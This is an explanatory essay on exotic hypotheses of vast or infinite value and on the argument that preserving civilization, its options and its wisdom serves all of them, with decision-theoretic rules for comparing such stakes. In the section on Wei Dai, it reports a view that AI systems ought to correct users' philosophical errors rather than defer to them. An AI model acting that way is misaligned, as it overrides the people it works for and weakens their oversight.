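# Exotic Sources of Vast Value and the Case for Preserving Civilization and Its Options

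## What the question is and the terms it needs

An exotic hypothesis is a claim that people could gain or lose vast or infinite value by a route that ordinary planning ignores. Examples include computers that run forever, new universes made in a laboratory, and rewards after death. Most of these claims look improbable, some wildly so, but the stakes are so large that improbability alone may not be reason enough to dismiss them. The subject goes back at least to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager on the existence of God, and now draws on cosmology, decision theory, and ethics.

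*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor who has $2,000 and two charities to choose from. One distributes bednets where malaria is endemic, and Wilkinson stipulates, for simplicity, that the money will certainly prevent one death. The other does speculative research on computing with positronium, an atom-like pairing of an electron with its antiparticle, which will be everywhere in the far future of the universe. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium computers might one day run human minds living blissful lives, and keep running them forever. The case assumes that these lives would matter as much as anyone else's. There is a minute chance that the $2,000 determines whether the research succeeds, and so brings infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Wilkinson calls the choice Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson,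 who first suggested computing with positronium.

Expected value is the usual tool for comparing a sure thing with a gamble. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving thirty people has an expected value of three lives, so by this measure it beats saving one person for sure, even though it has a nine-in-ten chance of saving nobody.

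Now suppose the donation has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the research succeed. (10¹⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.) If the prize were finite, it would have to exceed 10¹⁰⁰ lives for the research to have the higher expected value. With an infinite prize, the research has the higher expected value at any probability above zero, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite. This would be true even if the bednets saved a billion people.

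Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worse than a chance, however tiny, of a large enough good. Wilkinson states it using only finite values: for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* so large that getting *V* with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting *v* for certain. Under expected value, any *V* greater than *v*/ε is large enough, provided that value has no upper limit. Totalism, which ranks outcomes by the total value of all the lives in them, sets no such limit. Wilkinson defends fanaticism, though it strongly conflicts with his intuition. Beckstead (2013) uses the word "fanaticism" only for infinite prizes, and whether expected value works with infinities is a separate dispute. The philosopher Jeffrey Russell uses "Negative Fanaticism" for accepting a sure loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible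 one.

A direct bet is an action someone takes now to realize one particular exotic hypothesis, such as giving the $2,000 to the positronium researchers or funding research on how to create universes.

### Five exotic hypotheses

| Hypothesis | Where the value is | How anyone could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Endless computation | In minds that run on computers without end, in our own universe | Discover how to build such computers, then build them |
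| Baby universes | In lives inside new universes that branch off from ours | Create the conditions from which a universe grows |
| Simulation | In a larger world where someone runs ours on a computer | Escape into that world, or influence whoever is there |
| Acausal influence across an infinite cosmos | In lives too far away for any signal to reach | Choose well, because distant agents' choices go along with one's own |
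| Afterlife | In existence after death, perhaps eternal | Believe or behave as the true religion requires |

Dyson proposed that a thinking system could compute forever by cooling and slowing down. On his assumptions, a system at temperature *T* computes at a rate proportional to *T* but uses energy at a rate proportional to *T*², so cooling reduces its energy use faster than it slows its thought. If the temperature falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time, the number of computations grows like the logarithm of *t*, without limit, while the total energy used stays finite. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* gives the general condition that the temperature must fall as *t* to the power −α, with α above ½ and no greater than 1. The total energy used is infinite if α is ½ or less, and the number of computations is finite if α is greater than 1.

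Physicists have studied baby universes since the 1980s, and *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman, 2018) reviews how one might form. The process starts from a small patch of "false vacuum", a temporarily stable state of space with more energy than the lowest available state. The patch can cross an energy barrier by quantum tunnelling, despite having too little energy to climb it, and begin to expand. In one version, the patch spreads through the parent universe and consumes it, while in another it creates its own space to expand into and becomes a baby universe. At first, a wormhole, which is a tunnel between two regions of spacetime, connects the baby universe to ours and looks like a tiny black hole from our side. The wormhole then pinches shut, ending all causal contact between the two universes.

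The seed could have a mass of only about 10 kg, in a region with a radius of about 10⁻²⁴ cm, according to one calculation that Ansoldi and colleagues quote. But nobody has found a suitable seed, future accelerators may not reach the energies required, and the physicists running the accelerator might not be able to tell a new universe from a micro black hole. Linde, in *Hard Art of the Universe Creation*, estimated that the chance of success is more than negligible only under special assumptions about particle physics and at extreme temperatures. He also wondered whether the new universe could be of any use to us. Its usefulness to us hardly matters for the moral hypothesis, since the value would lie in the lives of whoever came to live there.

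The simulation hypothesis needs no such engineering. If our world runs on a computer, we can infer little about the world that contains the computer from the physics we observe. That outer world might allow infinite influence even if ours does not. *On infinite ethics* (Carlsmith 2022) lists this possibility alongside baby universes and "hypercomputers", machines that could do infinite amounts of computing.

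A person's decision has acausal influence on agents she cannot physically affect when their decisions correlate with hers or respond to predictions of hers. Similarly, two calculators of the same model show the same answer to the same sum, though no signal passes between them. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin write in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that recent cosmology indicates that every history with a non-zero probability happens in infinitely many regions of spacetime, so there are infinitely many civilizations exactly like ours. Carlsmith asks what this means for someone deciding between a $5,000 donation that saves a life and a family vacation. If she donates, that is strong evidence that all her distant near-copies donate too. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good the world is likely to be, given that one does it, so it treats her donation as saving infinitely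 many lives and giving up infinitely many vacations. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about, which is one life saved and one vacation given up. Carlsmith finds this route to infinite value more plausible than baby universes or hypercomputers, which he merely finds hard to rule out.

If there is an afterlife, one person's life could go on forever, so the stakes for that person may be infinite. Not everyone will count that as infinitely valuable for the world, since some people would prefer a finite benefit for each of a hundred people to an infinite benefit for one. Wilkinson built his own example out of many separate lives to avoid this disagreement.

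### Infinite value, catastrophe, options and maturity

Infinite value is value that exceeds every finite amount, usually because infinitely many lives or experiences are affected. For example, a scholarship fund that paid for one new student every year forever would eventually educate more students than any number you could name. But infinitely many benefits can still have a finite total. If each benefit is half the size of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first.

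An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of what the future could have been worth. Humanity could survive a catastrophe of the second kind, much as a farmer can outlive the ruin of a farm. A flood that destroys one harvest is terrible, but the farmer can plant again. If seawater ruins the soil for good, the farmer loses nearly everything the farm could have produced, though he may live on for decades.

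Option value is the extra value a choice has because it leaves later choices open until more is known. Travellers pay for it when they buy a refundable ticket for $230 instead of a non-refundable one for $200. The extra $30 makes sense for someone who may learn next week that a meeting has moved, but not for someone who is certain to go.

A civilization is mature when it has the knowledge and technology to judge exotic hypotheses and act on them. One that could make universes but had no idea whether it should would have only half of what maturity requires. Carlsmith writes of a "wise and technologically mature future", in which he imagines a civilization that has solved cosmology and physics, worked out the mathematics of every infinity that matters, and built an ethics on top of all that. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the limits of what civilizations could achieve, raises a further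 difficulty in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He suggests that we might be like primordial slime that takes photosynthesis for the greatest good, because there may be kinds of value that no existing brain can appreciate.

### How far our influence reaches

The universe could be infinite without infinite value being within anyone's causal reach. Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite* distinguishes the question of whether infinitely many galaxies exist from the question of whether something leaving our galaxy could reach infinitely many of them in the future.

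On the standard model of cosmology, the answer appears to be no. The expansion of space is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth today will never get beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years, measured by galaxies' current positions. A sphere of that radius holds between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars and about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those we can currently observe. In around 150 billion years, the expansion will isolate our small group of galaxies from all others.

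Dyson's scheme matters because a finite region could still hold infinitely many lives if life there never ended. The scheme works only if the universe never stops cooling, but in an accelerating universe, faint radiation from the cosmic horizon sets a minimum temperature. Ord puts this minimum at about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin and expects the universe to reach it in some 1.4 trillion years. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue more generally that any civilization can recover only finite energy and finite information, and that no finite system can perform infinitely many computations with finite energy. Garriga and colleagues, in *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, accept that an eternal civilization looks impossible, but propose sending messages to new regions of the universe so that our civilization would become one branch in an infinite tree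 of civilizations.

None of this is certain. Ord warns that the standard model is "not settled science", and that his limits may not hold if the expansion does not keep accelerating. *Mapping the Cosmological Expansion* (2008) listed collapse, a bounce into new expansion, and eternal but slowing expansion among the fates still possible at the time. Krauss and Starkman claim that their energy limit holds however the universe expands, except in the case of exotic gravitational effects. Barrow and Hervik, in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, describe model universes that expand at slightly different rates in different directions. A civilization there could draw on gravitational tidal energy and process an infinite number of bits.

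Even a small chance of affecting infinitely many lives can make an expected value infinite. Suppose a physicist is 99.9999% sure that we can affect only finitely many lives. That leaves one chance in a million that she is wrong, and a millionth of an infinite value is still infinite. The same is true at any confidence below 100%, and Carlsmith objects to complete certainty because a person who gives a hypothesis no chance at all has ruled out ever getting evidence for it. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) point out in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that the same may hold for decision theory. If people should treat doubt about which decision theory is correct like doubt about physics, even a slight credence in evidential decision theory could bring infinitely many distant lives into the calculation.

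However, infinite stakes affect a choice between two actions only if one of them makes an infinite good or harm predictably more or less likely. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider Boltzmann brains, conscious brains that might form by random fluctuation long after the stars have died. On some versions of the standard model there would be infinitely many, and moving a chair today could change which of them appear. But nobody has any evidence about which way the change would go, so the chances look the same whatever anyone does.

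### The decision in practice

Most people who face this problem are deciding where to give their savings or what to work on for the next thirty years. Carlsmith imagines someone who quits a job in preventing biological catastrophes to help humanity break out of the simulation, and someone else who converts to Catholicism because it seems slightly more likely than the other religions. Both are making direct bets on one hypothesis. According to the convergence claim, neither has to choose a hypothesis yet, because surviving, keeping options open and growing wiser is the right course now whichever exotic hypothesis is true, even though the value would lie somewhere different under each. A donor who takes all five hypotheses seriously may still not know whether she should spend her $2,000 any differently from someone who has never heard of them.

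## The argument that every exotic hypothesis recommends the same thing now

The main statements of the convergence claim come from three writers who reached it in different ways. Nick Bostrom was trying to repair a family of moral theories that break down in an infinite universe. Wei Dai was looking for more value than our universe seems able to hold. Joe Carlsmith had surveyed the ethics of infinite worlds and concluded that nobody understands the subject well enough to act on it.

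### Descendants who could create infinitely many people

*Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) discusses theories that judge acts by the total value of the world. If the world already contains infinite good and infinite bad, no finite act changes either total, so these theories seem to imply that nothing anyone does matters. One repair is the extended decision rule, under which people maximize the probability of infinite good minus the probability of infinite bad and use finite value only to break ties. But under this rule, the slightest change in the chance of an infinite good outweighs any finite sacrifice, so far-fetched scenarios could dominate people's moral thinking.

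Bostrom doesn't believe that the scenarios cancel out and leave ordinary considerations to decide, as a defender of the rule might hope. For every god who would reward an act with endless bliss, we can imagine another who would punish it just as severely. But the cancellation would have to be exact, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond", and people base the probabilities of such scenarios on loose analogies, the word of various authorities and gut feelings. If the probabilities failed to balance perfectly, the rule could oblige everyone to make enormous sacrifices because of a hunch.

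His other suggestion, nearly the reverse, is that infinite stakes may favour some acts over others, and that these are roughly the acts common morality already favours. Whether this is true depends on facts about the world, so the defender needs a stabilizing assumption, an empirical premise under which infinite stakes favour roughly the same acts as common morality. Bostrom gives two examples.

In the theological case, we are convinced that infinite value would by far most likely come from a God who holds humanity collectively responsible. Humans are the only intelligent species in a finite universe. If their combined moral merit passes a certain threshold, God gives them all infinitely long lives in heaven. Otherwise, he soon ends the world. Someone who believed this and followed the extended decision rule would behave well by traditional standards and encourage others to do the same.

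In the naturalistic example, the most likely route to infinite value is that our descendants discover new physics and use it to create infinitely many people in a cosmos that would otherwise have held only finitely many. If so, we should try to raise the chance that such descendants exist, that they gain this power, and that they use it for good. Bostrom admits that it isn't obvious which acts would do this, but ending world hunger seems more likely to help than to hurt, and genocide seems more likely to hurt. More generally, he thinks that working towards a decent society, in the traditional sense, looks like a good way to promote the eventual creation of infinite good.

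None of this has to be probable, because only the relative probabilities of our options matter. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that physics permits the technology. Suppose also that, if it does, a decent society has a 3% chance of surviving to build it and using it well, while a violent society has a 2% chance. The overall chances are then 3 in 100 billion and 2 in 100 billion. Both are tiny, but the decent society's chance is one and a half times as large, and that ratio would be the same if the chance that physics permits the technology were one in a trillion.

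The probability of the physics drops out of this comparison only because both societies depend on the same physics. Suppose a rival hypothesis favoured the violent society. Write *p* for the probability of a hypothesis, and *d* for how much the choice of society changes the chance of the payoff if that hypothesis is true. The decent society is then better only if *p*₁*d*₁ under the first hypothesis is greater than *p*₂*d*₂ under its rival, so the probabilities of the hypotheses matter. Bostrom avoids this difficulty by supposing, in both examples, that one scenario is by far the most likely.

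Bostrom concludes that accepting the rule might not change anyone's behaviour very radically. He agrees that, under the rule, even a little progress in cosmology, theology or philosophy could be enormously valuable. Someone with no idea which scenario is most likely might therefore conclude that studying infinite prospects should come before everything else. But Bostrom adds that indirect contributions also count, and that a fairer, richer and better-educated society may be an efficient way to get people to understand these prospects and governments to take account of them.

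Bostrom is more troubled by the reason for the behaviour. On this account, genocide is ultimately wrong because it lowers the chance of an infinite good or raises the chance of an infinite bad, and he finds that justification "too brittle and too rationalistic". A defender can reply that the immediate reasons remain the familiar ones, such as the suffering, the wars that follow and the lost chances of friendship and trade. Most people don't know the ultimate reason, but most haven't heard of Kant's ethics either, and that isn't considered an objection to Kant. Bostrom isn't satisfied, because if physicists became ever more confident that nothing we do affects the total value of the world, the case against genocide would depend on an ever smaller chance that they were wrong. He concludes that needing a stabilizing assumption is a drawback of the rule, and that it isn't clear that a strong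 enough one is true.

### Ways out of a simulation

Wei Dai (2018), in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, begins with the thought that someone who wants as many good lives as possible may be disappointed that our universe isn't larger. If we live in a simulation, however, we might be able to move to a bigger or richer universe, the one that contains the computer. Dai thinks it likely that such simulations exist if something like the physicist Max Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis is true, according to which every mathematical structure is physically real. Bostrom's well-known simulation argument concerns future humans who simulate their ancestors, presumably in a universe much like ours. Dai is interested in universes with far greater resources, and he suggests four ways of getting out:

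- We could exploit a flaw in the hardware or software of the computer.
- We could exploit a flaw in the psychology of whoever runs it.
- The simulators might let us out from altruism or some other moral motive.
- They might let us out for reasons of their own, such as wanting someone to talk to or play with.

Some simulations may have no simulators, because a very large universe could contain a natural process that happens to reproduce ours. Only the first method would help in those cases.

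Dai would leave the search to a superintelligence descended from us, a mind far more capable than any human's, rather than have anyone try these methods today. The superintelligence would first work out whether searching is a good idea. If so, it would use part of our universe's resources to look for larger universes that simulate ours, or that our decisions affect in some other way, and then determine what to do about them.

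Dai worries about philosophical mistakes because he expects no feedback on them like the feedback an engineer gets when a bridge falls down. A civilization might never realize that it could affect larger universes. It might miscalculate the expected value of trying, not know how to value the strange beings it found there, or choose a poor way of leaving our own. Any of these mistakes could waste more value than our universe could hold. He concludes that the task for now is to protect and improve our civilization's philosophical competence. The best opportunity he can foresee is the arrival of advanced AI. He wants AI systems to get better at philosophy as they get better at everything else, so that they can correct their users' philosophical errors instead of deferring to them.

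Dai asks whether his argument is a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promised benefit is large enough, expected value favours paying him. Dai isn't sure whether his argument has the same problem. He says that whoever eventually solves the puzzle might also discover that we shouldn't try to leave our simulation, for much the same reasons that we shouldn't pay the mugger. But he doubts that the two cases are similar enough to make this very likely, and he points out that he is recommending that we get into a position to find out what the right thing to do is, which is unlike paying the mugger.

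Dai's answer is only partly convincing. Building philosophical competence takes money and attention, and someone who did it purely for a minute chance of leaving a simulation would still be giving in to the mugger, only gradually. The answer works much better for people who already want a philosophically competent civilization for other reasons, because the exotic hypothesis then has to justify only the extra money and attention they devote to that goal.

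### Leaving the work to successors

Carlsmith's version rests on how little anyone knows about infinite ethics. An infinite row of people, numbered from one, might exist in either of two worlds. In the first, every fourth person has a good life and the rest have neutral lives. In the second, every second person has a good life and the rest have neutral lives. The second world looks better, since it is better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody. But both worlds contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many neutral ones, so the people in one can be paired one-to-one with equally well-off people in the other. If it doesn't matter who has which life, the two worlds are equally good. *On infinite ethics* shows that these two conclusions can't both be right, even though the reasoning for each starts from principles that almost everyone would accept.

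Carlsmith says that we are not "a few papers away" from a solution, which may need concepts that present-day minds can't grasp. He trusts a wise and powerful civilization to deal with such questions much better than people today, himself included, who have thought about them for weeks or years. He advises us to help humanity become such a civilization and "to let our successors take it from there". He can easily imagine them being horrified at how casually we treated the possibility of helping or harming infinitely many people, and he doesn't expect them to decide that infinities were a distraction.

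He develops the idea in his doctoral thesis, *A stranger priority* (2022). Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a central moral priority, and he distinguishes two kinds. "Welfare longtermism" aims at the well-being of the finite number of people who might live in the part of the universe we can affect. "Wisdom longtermism" aims at reaching a wise and empowered civilization, whatever turns out to matter. Simulations and infinite worlds could upset the calculations behind the welfare version, and he thinks the wisdom version is less vulnerable to them.

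In the interview *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), Carlsmith proposes acting on a potentially important exotic idea now only if doing so looks "actively better than having the future people deal with it". He thinks it worthwhile for a few people to check for exceptions that can't wait. But he also recalls Bostrom's image of someone digging a hole by hand while a bulldozer is on its way. If people are about to learn far more than they know now, the diggers might do better to make sure that the bulldozer goes to the right place.

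Carlsmith doesn't claim that his strategy is safe. A civilization might become wise only to learn that it should have done something else centuries earlier, when it still could. He says he hasn't made a rigorous case for the strategy, which would require estimating how likely and how good various futures are, what more information is worth, and what the alternatives are.

### The argument in five premises

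Most of what these writers say fits into a single argument, though none of them sets it out in this form:

1. Realizing the vast payoff takes knowledge or power that nobody has yet.
2. Waiting until someone has it loses little.
3. Surviving with options open and growing wiser improves the prospects under many exotic hypotheses at once.
4. Those who survive will probably use their power well.
5. Acting on one exotic hypothesis now risks errors that nobody can undo.

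Therefore, people today should survive, keep options open and grow wiser, and should leave direct bets to a mature civilization.

All three writers rely on our present lack of knowledge or power. Bostrom's naturalistic example depends on undiscovered physics, Dai's plan requires a superintelligence, and Carlsmith's advice requires people who understand infinite ethics. If someone today could obtain the value an exotic hypothesis describes through an ordinary act, this part of the argument wouldn't apply to that person.

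Bostrom, Dai and Carlsmith say much less about what might be lost by waiting. The question hardly comes up in Bostrom's naturalistic example, because nobody alive could create the infinitely many people anyway. Dai assumes that a way out of the simulation will still exist when a superintelligence looks for one. Carlsmith's test is meant to check whether waiting would lose anything. He also reports a suggestion from the philosopher Nick Beckstead that a project's chance of producing infinite value may not be proportional to the resources behind it. If so, a civilization that lost a few galaxies by starting late might be just as able to build an endless computer.

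Carlsmith relies most on the premise that one course of action serves many hypotheses, including hypercomputers, baby universes, acausal influence and possibilities no one has thought of yet. Dai uses a narrower version, since all the routes he describes lead to larger universes and call for good philosophy. Bostrom doesn't need the premise, because each of his examples has one dominant scenario. Strikingly, though, the hypotheses of a demanding God and an undiscovered technology both give us reason to want a decent society.

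Spending on humanity's survival has the advantage of helping under every exotic hypothesis, but a sufficiently effective bet on one hypothesis can still be better. Suppose that exactly one of five hypotheses is true, that all five are equally likely, and that the prize is the same under each. A donor could put $2,000 into a direct bet on one of them, which adds three in a billion to the chance of the prize if she has picked the true hypothesis and nothing if she hasn't. Or she could spend it on humanity's survival, which adds one in a billion whichever hypothesis is true. She has a one in five chance of picking correctly, so the direct bet adds 0.6 in a billion on average, and survival is the better use of her money. If a correct direct bet added six in a billion instead, its average would be 1.2 in a billion, and it would be the better choice.

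None of the three assumes that survivors will use their power well. Bostrom thinks people today should try to bring about a future in which our descendants use their technology "for good ends". Dai wants to improve philosophical competence because he fears that a powerful civilization might lack it. Wiblin and colleagues report that Carlsmith warns against assuming the future will be wise as long as humanity avoids extinction. The assumption that survivors will use their power well therefore matters most to someone whose work affects only survival. A person who deflects asteroids makes it more likely that we will have descendants but doesn't make them wiser, so she has to hope that they will be wise enough without her help.

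Dai and Carlsmith fear somewhat different grave mistakes. Carlsmith distrusts people who upend their lives for an exotic idea today. A far more advanced civilization could also make the errors on Dai's list, so waiting helps only if philosophy improves in the meantime. Bostrom doesn't use the premise in his examples, and his rule would favour an immediate direct bet if that bet had the best odds. The danger also varies widely between bets. Someone who attracted the simulators' attention might be unable to undo it, whereas a donor who gave $2,000 to research on positronium computers would probably just lose $2,000. Against such small bets, the argument has to rely on our ignorance and on the wide usefulness of survival.

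### Whether the conclusion is too convenient

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis (2016) imagines a conversation about charity. Oliver has just shown that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says that she cares mainly about human welfare, and Oliver replies that giving to the opera is best for that too. Most people will suspect that Oliver recommends the opera only because he likes it.

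The suspicion has a statistical basis. Very fast servers tend to be good tennis players, but the fastest server in the world is rarely the best player, because many people serve almost as fast and some of them are bound to be better at the rest of the game. Training for the fastest possible serve may also take time away from other skills. Similarly, the best option by one standard is often good by another, but seldom the best. Lewis notes that one option being best by both standards is less surprising if there are few candidates or the standards are very closely correlated. He also describes it as a warning sign of bias when someone accepts an important new belief that ought to change her priorities, then finds fresh reasons for doing exactly what she was doing before.

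The convergence claim plainly shows that sign. Exotic hypotheses locate value in places as different as laboratory-made universes and the afterlife, yet they supposedly all support projects that the claim's defenders already liked. Dai presents larger universes as "another reason" to want philosophically capable AI. Carlsmith's advice supports work on the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival, which he has done himself. Bostrom is the most open about it, since he introduces stabilizing assumptions to prevent a moral theory from leading to unacceptable advice.

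In the comments on *Why I'm a fanatic*, an essay defending fanaticism, a reader makes a similar complaint. Fanatics often seem to think their view changes little about what they should support, and the reader finds this implausible. If a stable totalitarian society offered a slightly better chance of infinite value than a free and happy one, the reader argues, a fanatic should back the totalitarian society. The essay's author replied that fanaticism had made the causes worth supporting "a bit more Longtermist", but that it will generally lead to conventionally good acts, because in one of the more plausible scenarios for infinite value, God exists and people strengthen an eternal relationship by helping one another. This reply is close to Bostrom's theological example and has the same weakness, since it works only if that scenario outweighs others that recommend something else.

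Shiller (2022) reaches a very different conclusion in *Fanatical EAs should support very weird projects*. ("EAs" are effective altruists, who look for the ways to do the most good.) He thinks fanatics should work on projects such as creating extra branches of the quantum universe, converting people to a religion or searching for even stranger possibilities, and he takes this as a reason to reject fanaticism.

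Oliver may be biased and still be right, as Lewis points out, so the convergence claim should be judged on its merits. The best argument for it is that different ends often share means. A student who hasn't decided between law, medicine and engineering does well to learn mathematics and look after her health, and nobody finds this suspicious, because it is easy to see how each career depends on them. Likewise, people who would build endless computers or create universes must first exist and know what they are doing. One reader made this point to Shiller, arguing that if baby universes or unlimited computing are possible, an advanced and stable civilization is much more likely to produce them than a few people making wild gambles today. Shiller thought this was fair, but said it wasn't obvious that research into absurd possibilities should wait, since people might have more influence now than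 later.

In Lewis's terms, the standards are closely correlated because an extinct civilization scores zero on all of them. Oliver has no comparable argument for opera. He could say that it makes some people happier, but not that every other way of improving human welfare depends on it.

This answers the charge that the agreement must be a coincidence or a product of bias, but it doesn't prove that the shared means are the best option. They may be good for every hypothesis without being best for any of them, or even best on average. For the donor with a sufficiently effective direct bet, for example, that bet is better on average. Lewis himself is much less suspicious of people who claim only that an option is good by several standards than of those who claim it is best by all of them.

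Exotic hypotheses can also support the same general advice without supporting the same project. "Survive, keep options open and grow wiser" covers thousands of uses for $2,000. Bostrom's example of ending hunger, Dai's hope for philosophically competent AI and Carlsmith's concern with reaching a wise future all fit that advice, but each would lead the donor to a different organisation. A defender who wants to tell the donor where to give has to show that the hypotheses still recommend the same thing at that level of detail.

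Finally, the reply covers only payoffs that depend on what later generations can do. If a religion promises eternal life to those who convert before they die, a wiser civilization in a thousand years will come too late to help anyone alive today.

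## Choosing a rule for comparing small chances of vast value

Suppose a donor can give $2,000 either to a fund that reduces the risk of human extinction or to a laboratory that studies how to make baby universes. A defender of the convergence claim tells her that the fund is the best choice on every exotic hypothesis. To judge whether that is true, she needs a rule for ranking tiny chances of making a vast difference, because on each hypothesis either gift offers only such a chance. Philosophers disagree about what the rule should be. The two gifts are equally good under some rules and can't be compared under others, in which case the fund isn't the best choice on any hypothesis.

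Bostrom separates two steps in judging acts by the value of the worlds they lead to. The first is to add up the value in each possible world, usually with ordinary arithmetic. The second is to use those totals to choose an act, usually by expected value. Infinite worlds cause problems at both steps, and the proposed repairs change one or the other.

### Plain expected value

In Dyson's Wager, expected value seemed to settle the choice in favor of research on positronium computers, because the research had some chance of producing infinite value and the bednets had none. Outside the thought experiment, the bednets have a chance too, because a child who survives malaria might grow up to be the physicist who makes the computers work. Even if that chance is only 1 in 10²⁰⁰, the expected value of the bednets is also infinite, so expected value no longer favors either gift. It also gives the donor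 no reason to prefer a 90% chance of infinitely many blissful lives to a one-in-a-million chance of the same thing, because multiplying infinity by either probability gives infinity.

Outcomes are even harder to compare when harm can be infinite too. If infinitely many people each gain a dollar and infinitely many others each lose one, we can pair every loser with a gainer and conclude that the total is zero. Or we can set aside a million gainers first, pair off the rest, and conclude that the total is a million dollars. Bostrom calls a world "canonically infinite" if it contains infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad things, none of them smaller than some fixed size. He thinks current cosmology makes it likely that we live in one. Anyone who thinks there is some chance of this can't calculate the expected value of any act, so she can't say that survival is better than extinction.

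It would be natural to blame infinity and insist that every outcome have a finite value. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the trouble would remain. He begins with a known puzzle called the Pasadena game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, the payoff is 2ⁿ/*n*, which is a gain when *n* is odd and a loss when *n* is even. The chance of needing exactly *n* tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value is the sum

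1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

Added in this order, the terms sum to about 0.69. If we take two gains for every loss, as in 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 and so on, they sum to about 1.04. With the right order, they can sum to any number. Reordering the terms doesn't change the outcomes or their probabilities, so the game has no expected value, and neither does any gamble that includes even a slight chance of playing it.

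Wilkinson concedes that a sceptic may be reasonable in claiming to know that nobody will ever play the Pasadena game, but his main argument uses a model of the distant future instead. In this model, life is scattered across separate clusters that the expansion of space eventually isolates from one another, so no single disaster can destroy them all. In any period, each cluster may found a new one or die out, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. The total value of the future depends on the total number of years the clusters last, added together, and on whether an average year in a cluster is good or bad. For simplicity, Wilkinson first assumes that good and bad are equally likely.

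He replaces the complicated distribution that results with a simpler one that behaves the same way. He calls it the Aquila game, and its probability density is

*p*(*v*) = *a* / (*b* + |*v*|√|*v*|)

where *v* is the total value of the future and *a* and *b* are positive constants. For large *v*, the probability shrinks in proportion to *v* to the power 3/2. The value itself grows in proportion to *v*, so the product of the two shrinks only as 1/√*v*, and adding up those products from zero to some large value *V* gives a sum that grows like √*V*. Looking a hundred times further out makes the sum about ten times as large, without limit. The good half of the distribution therefore contributes infinity, the bad half contributes minus infinity, and the expected value is undefined even though every outcome is finite.

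The problem remains even though good futures may be likelier than bad ones, because the good and bad halves of the distribution each still add up to infinity. Wilkinson accepts that endless growth may be physically impossible, but giving the model even a small probability makes the whole calculation fail. Someone who gives it that probability can't use plain expected value to say that saving a child is better than doing nothing, that a higher chance of human survival is better than a lower one, or even that two breakfast cereals are equally good when both leave the future unchanged.

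One option is to give each further unit of value less weight when comparing risks, so that extreme outcomes stop dominating. This makes people sensitive to risk, which Wilkinson would rather avoid. He prefers invariant value theory, in which we order a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, cut an equal slice of probability from each end, say the worst 1% and the best 1%, and calculate the expected value of what remains. If the result approaches a single number as the slices shrink toward zero, that number is the gamble's value. The symmetric Aquila game gets a value of zero. To compare two lopsided games, Wilkinson orders the outcomes of both in this way and trims the difference between them.

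With this repair, a higher chance of survival is an improvement if the future is more likely to be good than bad, and any increase, however small, outweighs any finite benefit to people alive today. So the donor can rank the extinction fund above bednets if the fund does improve the odds of survival. But the theory violates independence, the principle that mixing the same third prospect into two options never changes which is better. Wilkinson replies that any theory that keeps independence here has to give up something else just as plausible. He also warns that his theory might fail under more complicated models of the future.

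### The extended decision rule

Bostrom's extended decision rule replaces the second step, the choice of an act. Write P(+|A) for the probability that the world contains infinite good and at most finite bad, given that someone does act A. Write P(−|A) for the probability that it contains infinite bad and at most finite good. The rule has two stages:

1. Choose the act for which P(+|A) − P(−|A) is largest.
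2. If several acts tie, choose the one among them with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

Suppose act A has a 0.0003 chance of infinite good and a 0.0001 chance of infinite bad, while act B has chances of 0.00025 and 0.00002. Subtracting the chance of infinite bad from the chance of infinite good gives 0.0002 for A and 0.00023 for B, so B is the right act, even though A has the better chance of infinite good. B would still be right if A also saved a billion lives for certain. Those lives would affect the choice only if the two differences were equal, as they would be if A's chance of infinite bad were 0.00007.

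The second stage allows the rule to guide ordinary moral choices even if the world may be infinite. If the world is canonically infinite, nothing anyone does changes its total value. If it is finite, feeding the starving is better than genocide. Feeding the starving is therefore never worse and might be better, which seems reason enough to choose it. The first stage is far more troubling. Bostrom imagines an act that raises the chance of infinite good by one in ten thousand trillion but is certain to destroy a million species like ours. The rule requires this act if it has no effect on the chance of infinite bad.

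Carlsmith raises a different objection, about worlds with both infinite good and infinite bad. Under Bostrom's definitions, these worlds count toward neither P(+|A) nor P(−|A). If one act would probably lead to infinitely many blissful lives and infinitely many stubbed toes, and another would probably lead to infinitely many lives of torture and infinitely many lollipops, nearly everyone would choose the first. But the first stage of the rule ignores both outcomes because they are mixed, and the second stage considers only finite worlds. The rule therefore doesn't favor either act on the basis of these outcomes.

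The objection especially damages the convergence claim because the futures its defenders hope for are probably mixed. Suppose our descendants create endless universes in which 999 of every 1,000 lives are wonderful and the other is miserable. These universes would contain infinitely many miserable lives, so creating them would add nothing to P(+|A). If the cosmos is already canonically infinite, no purely good infinite future is available. The rule can recommend survival only because our descendants might produce infinite good in an otherwise finite world while keeping the harm finite.

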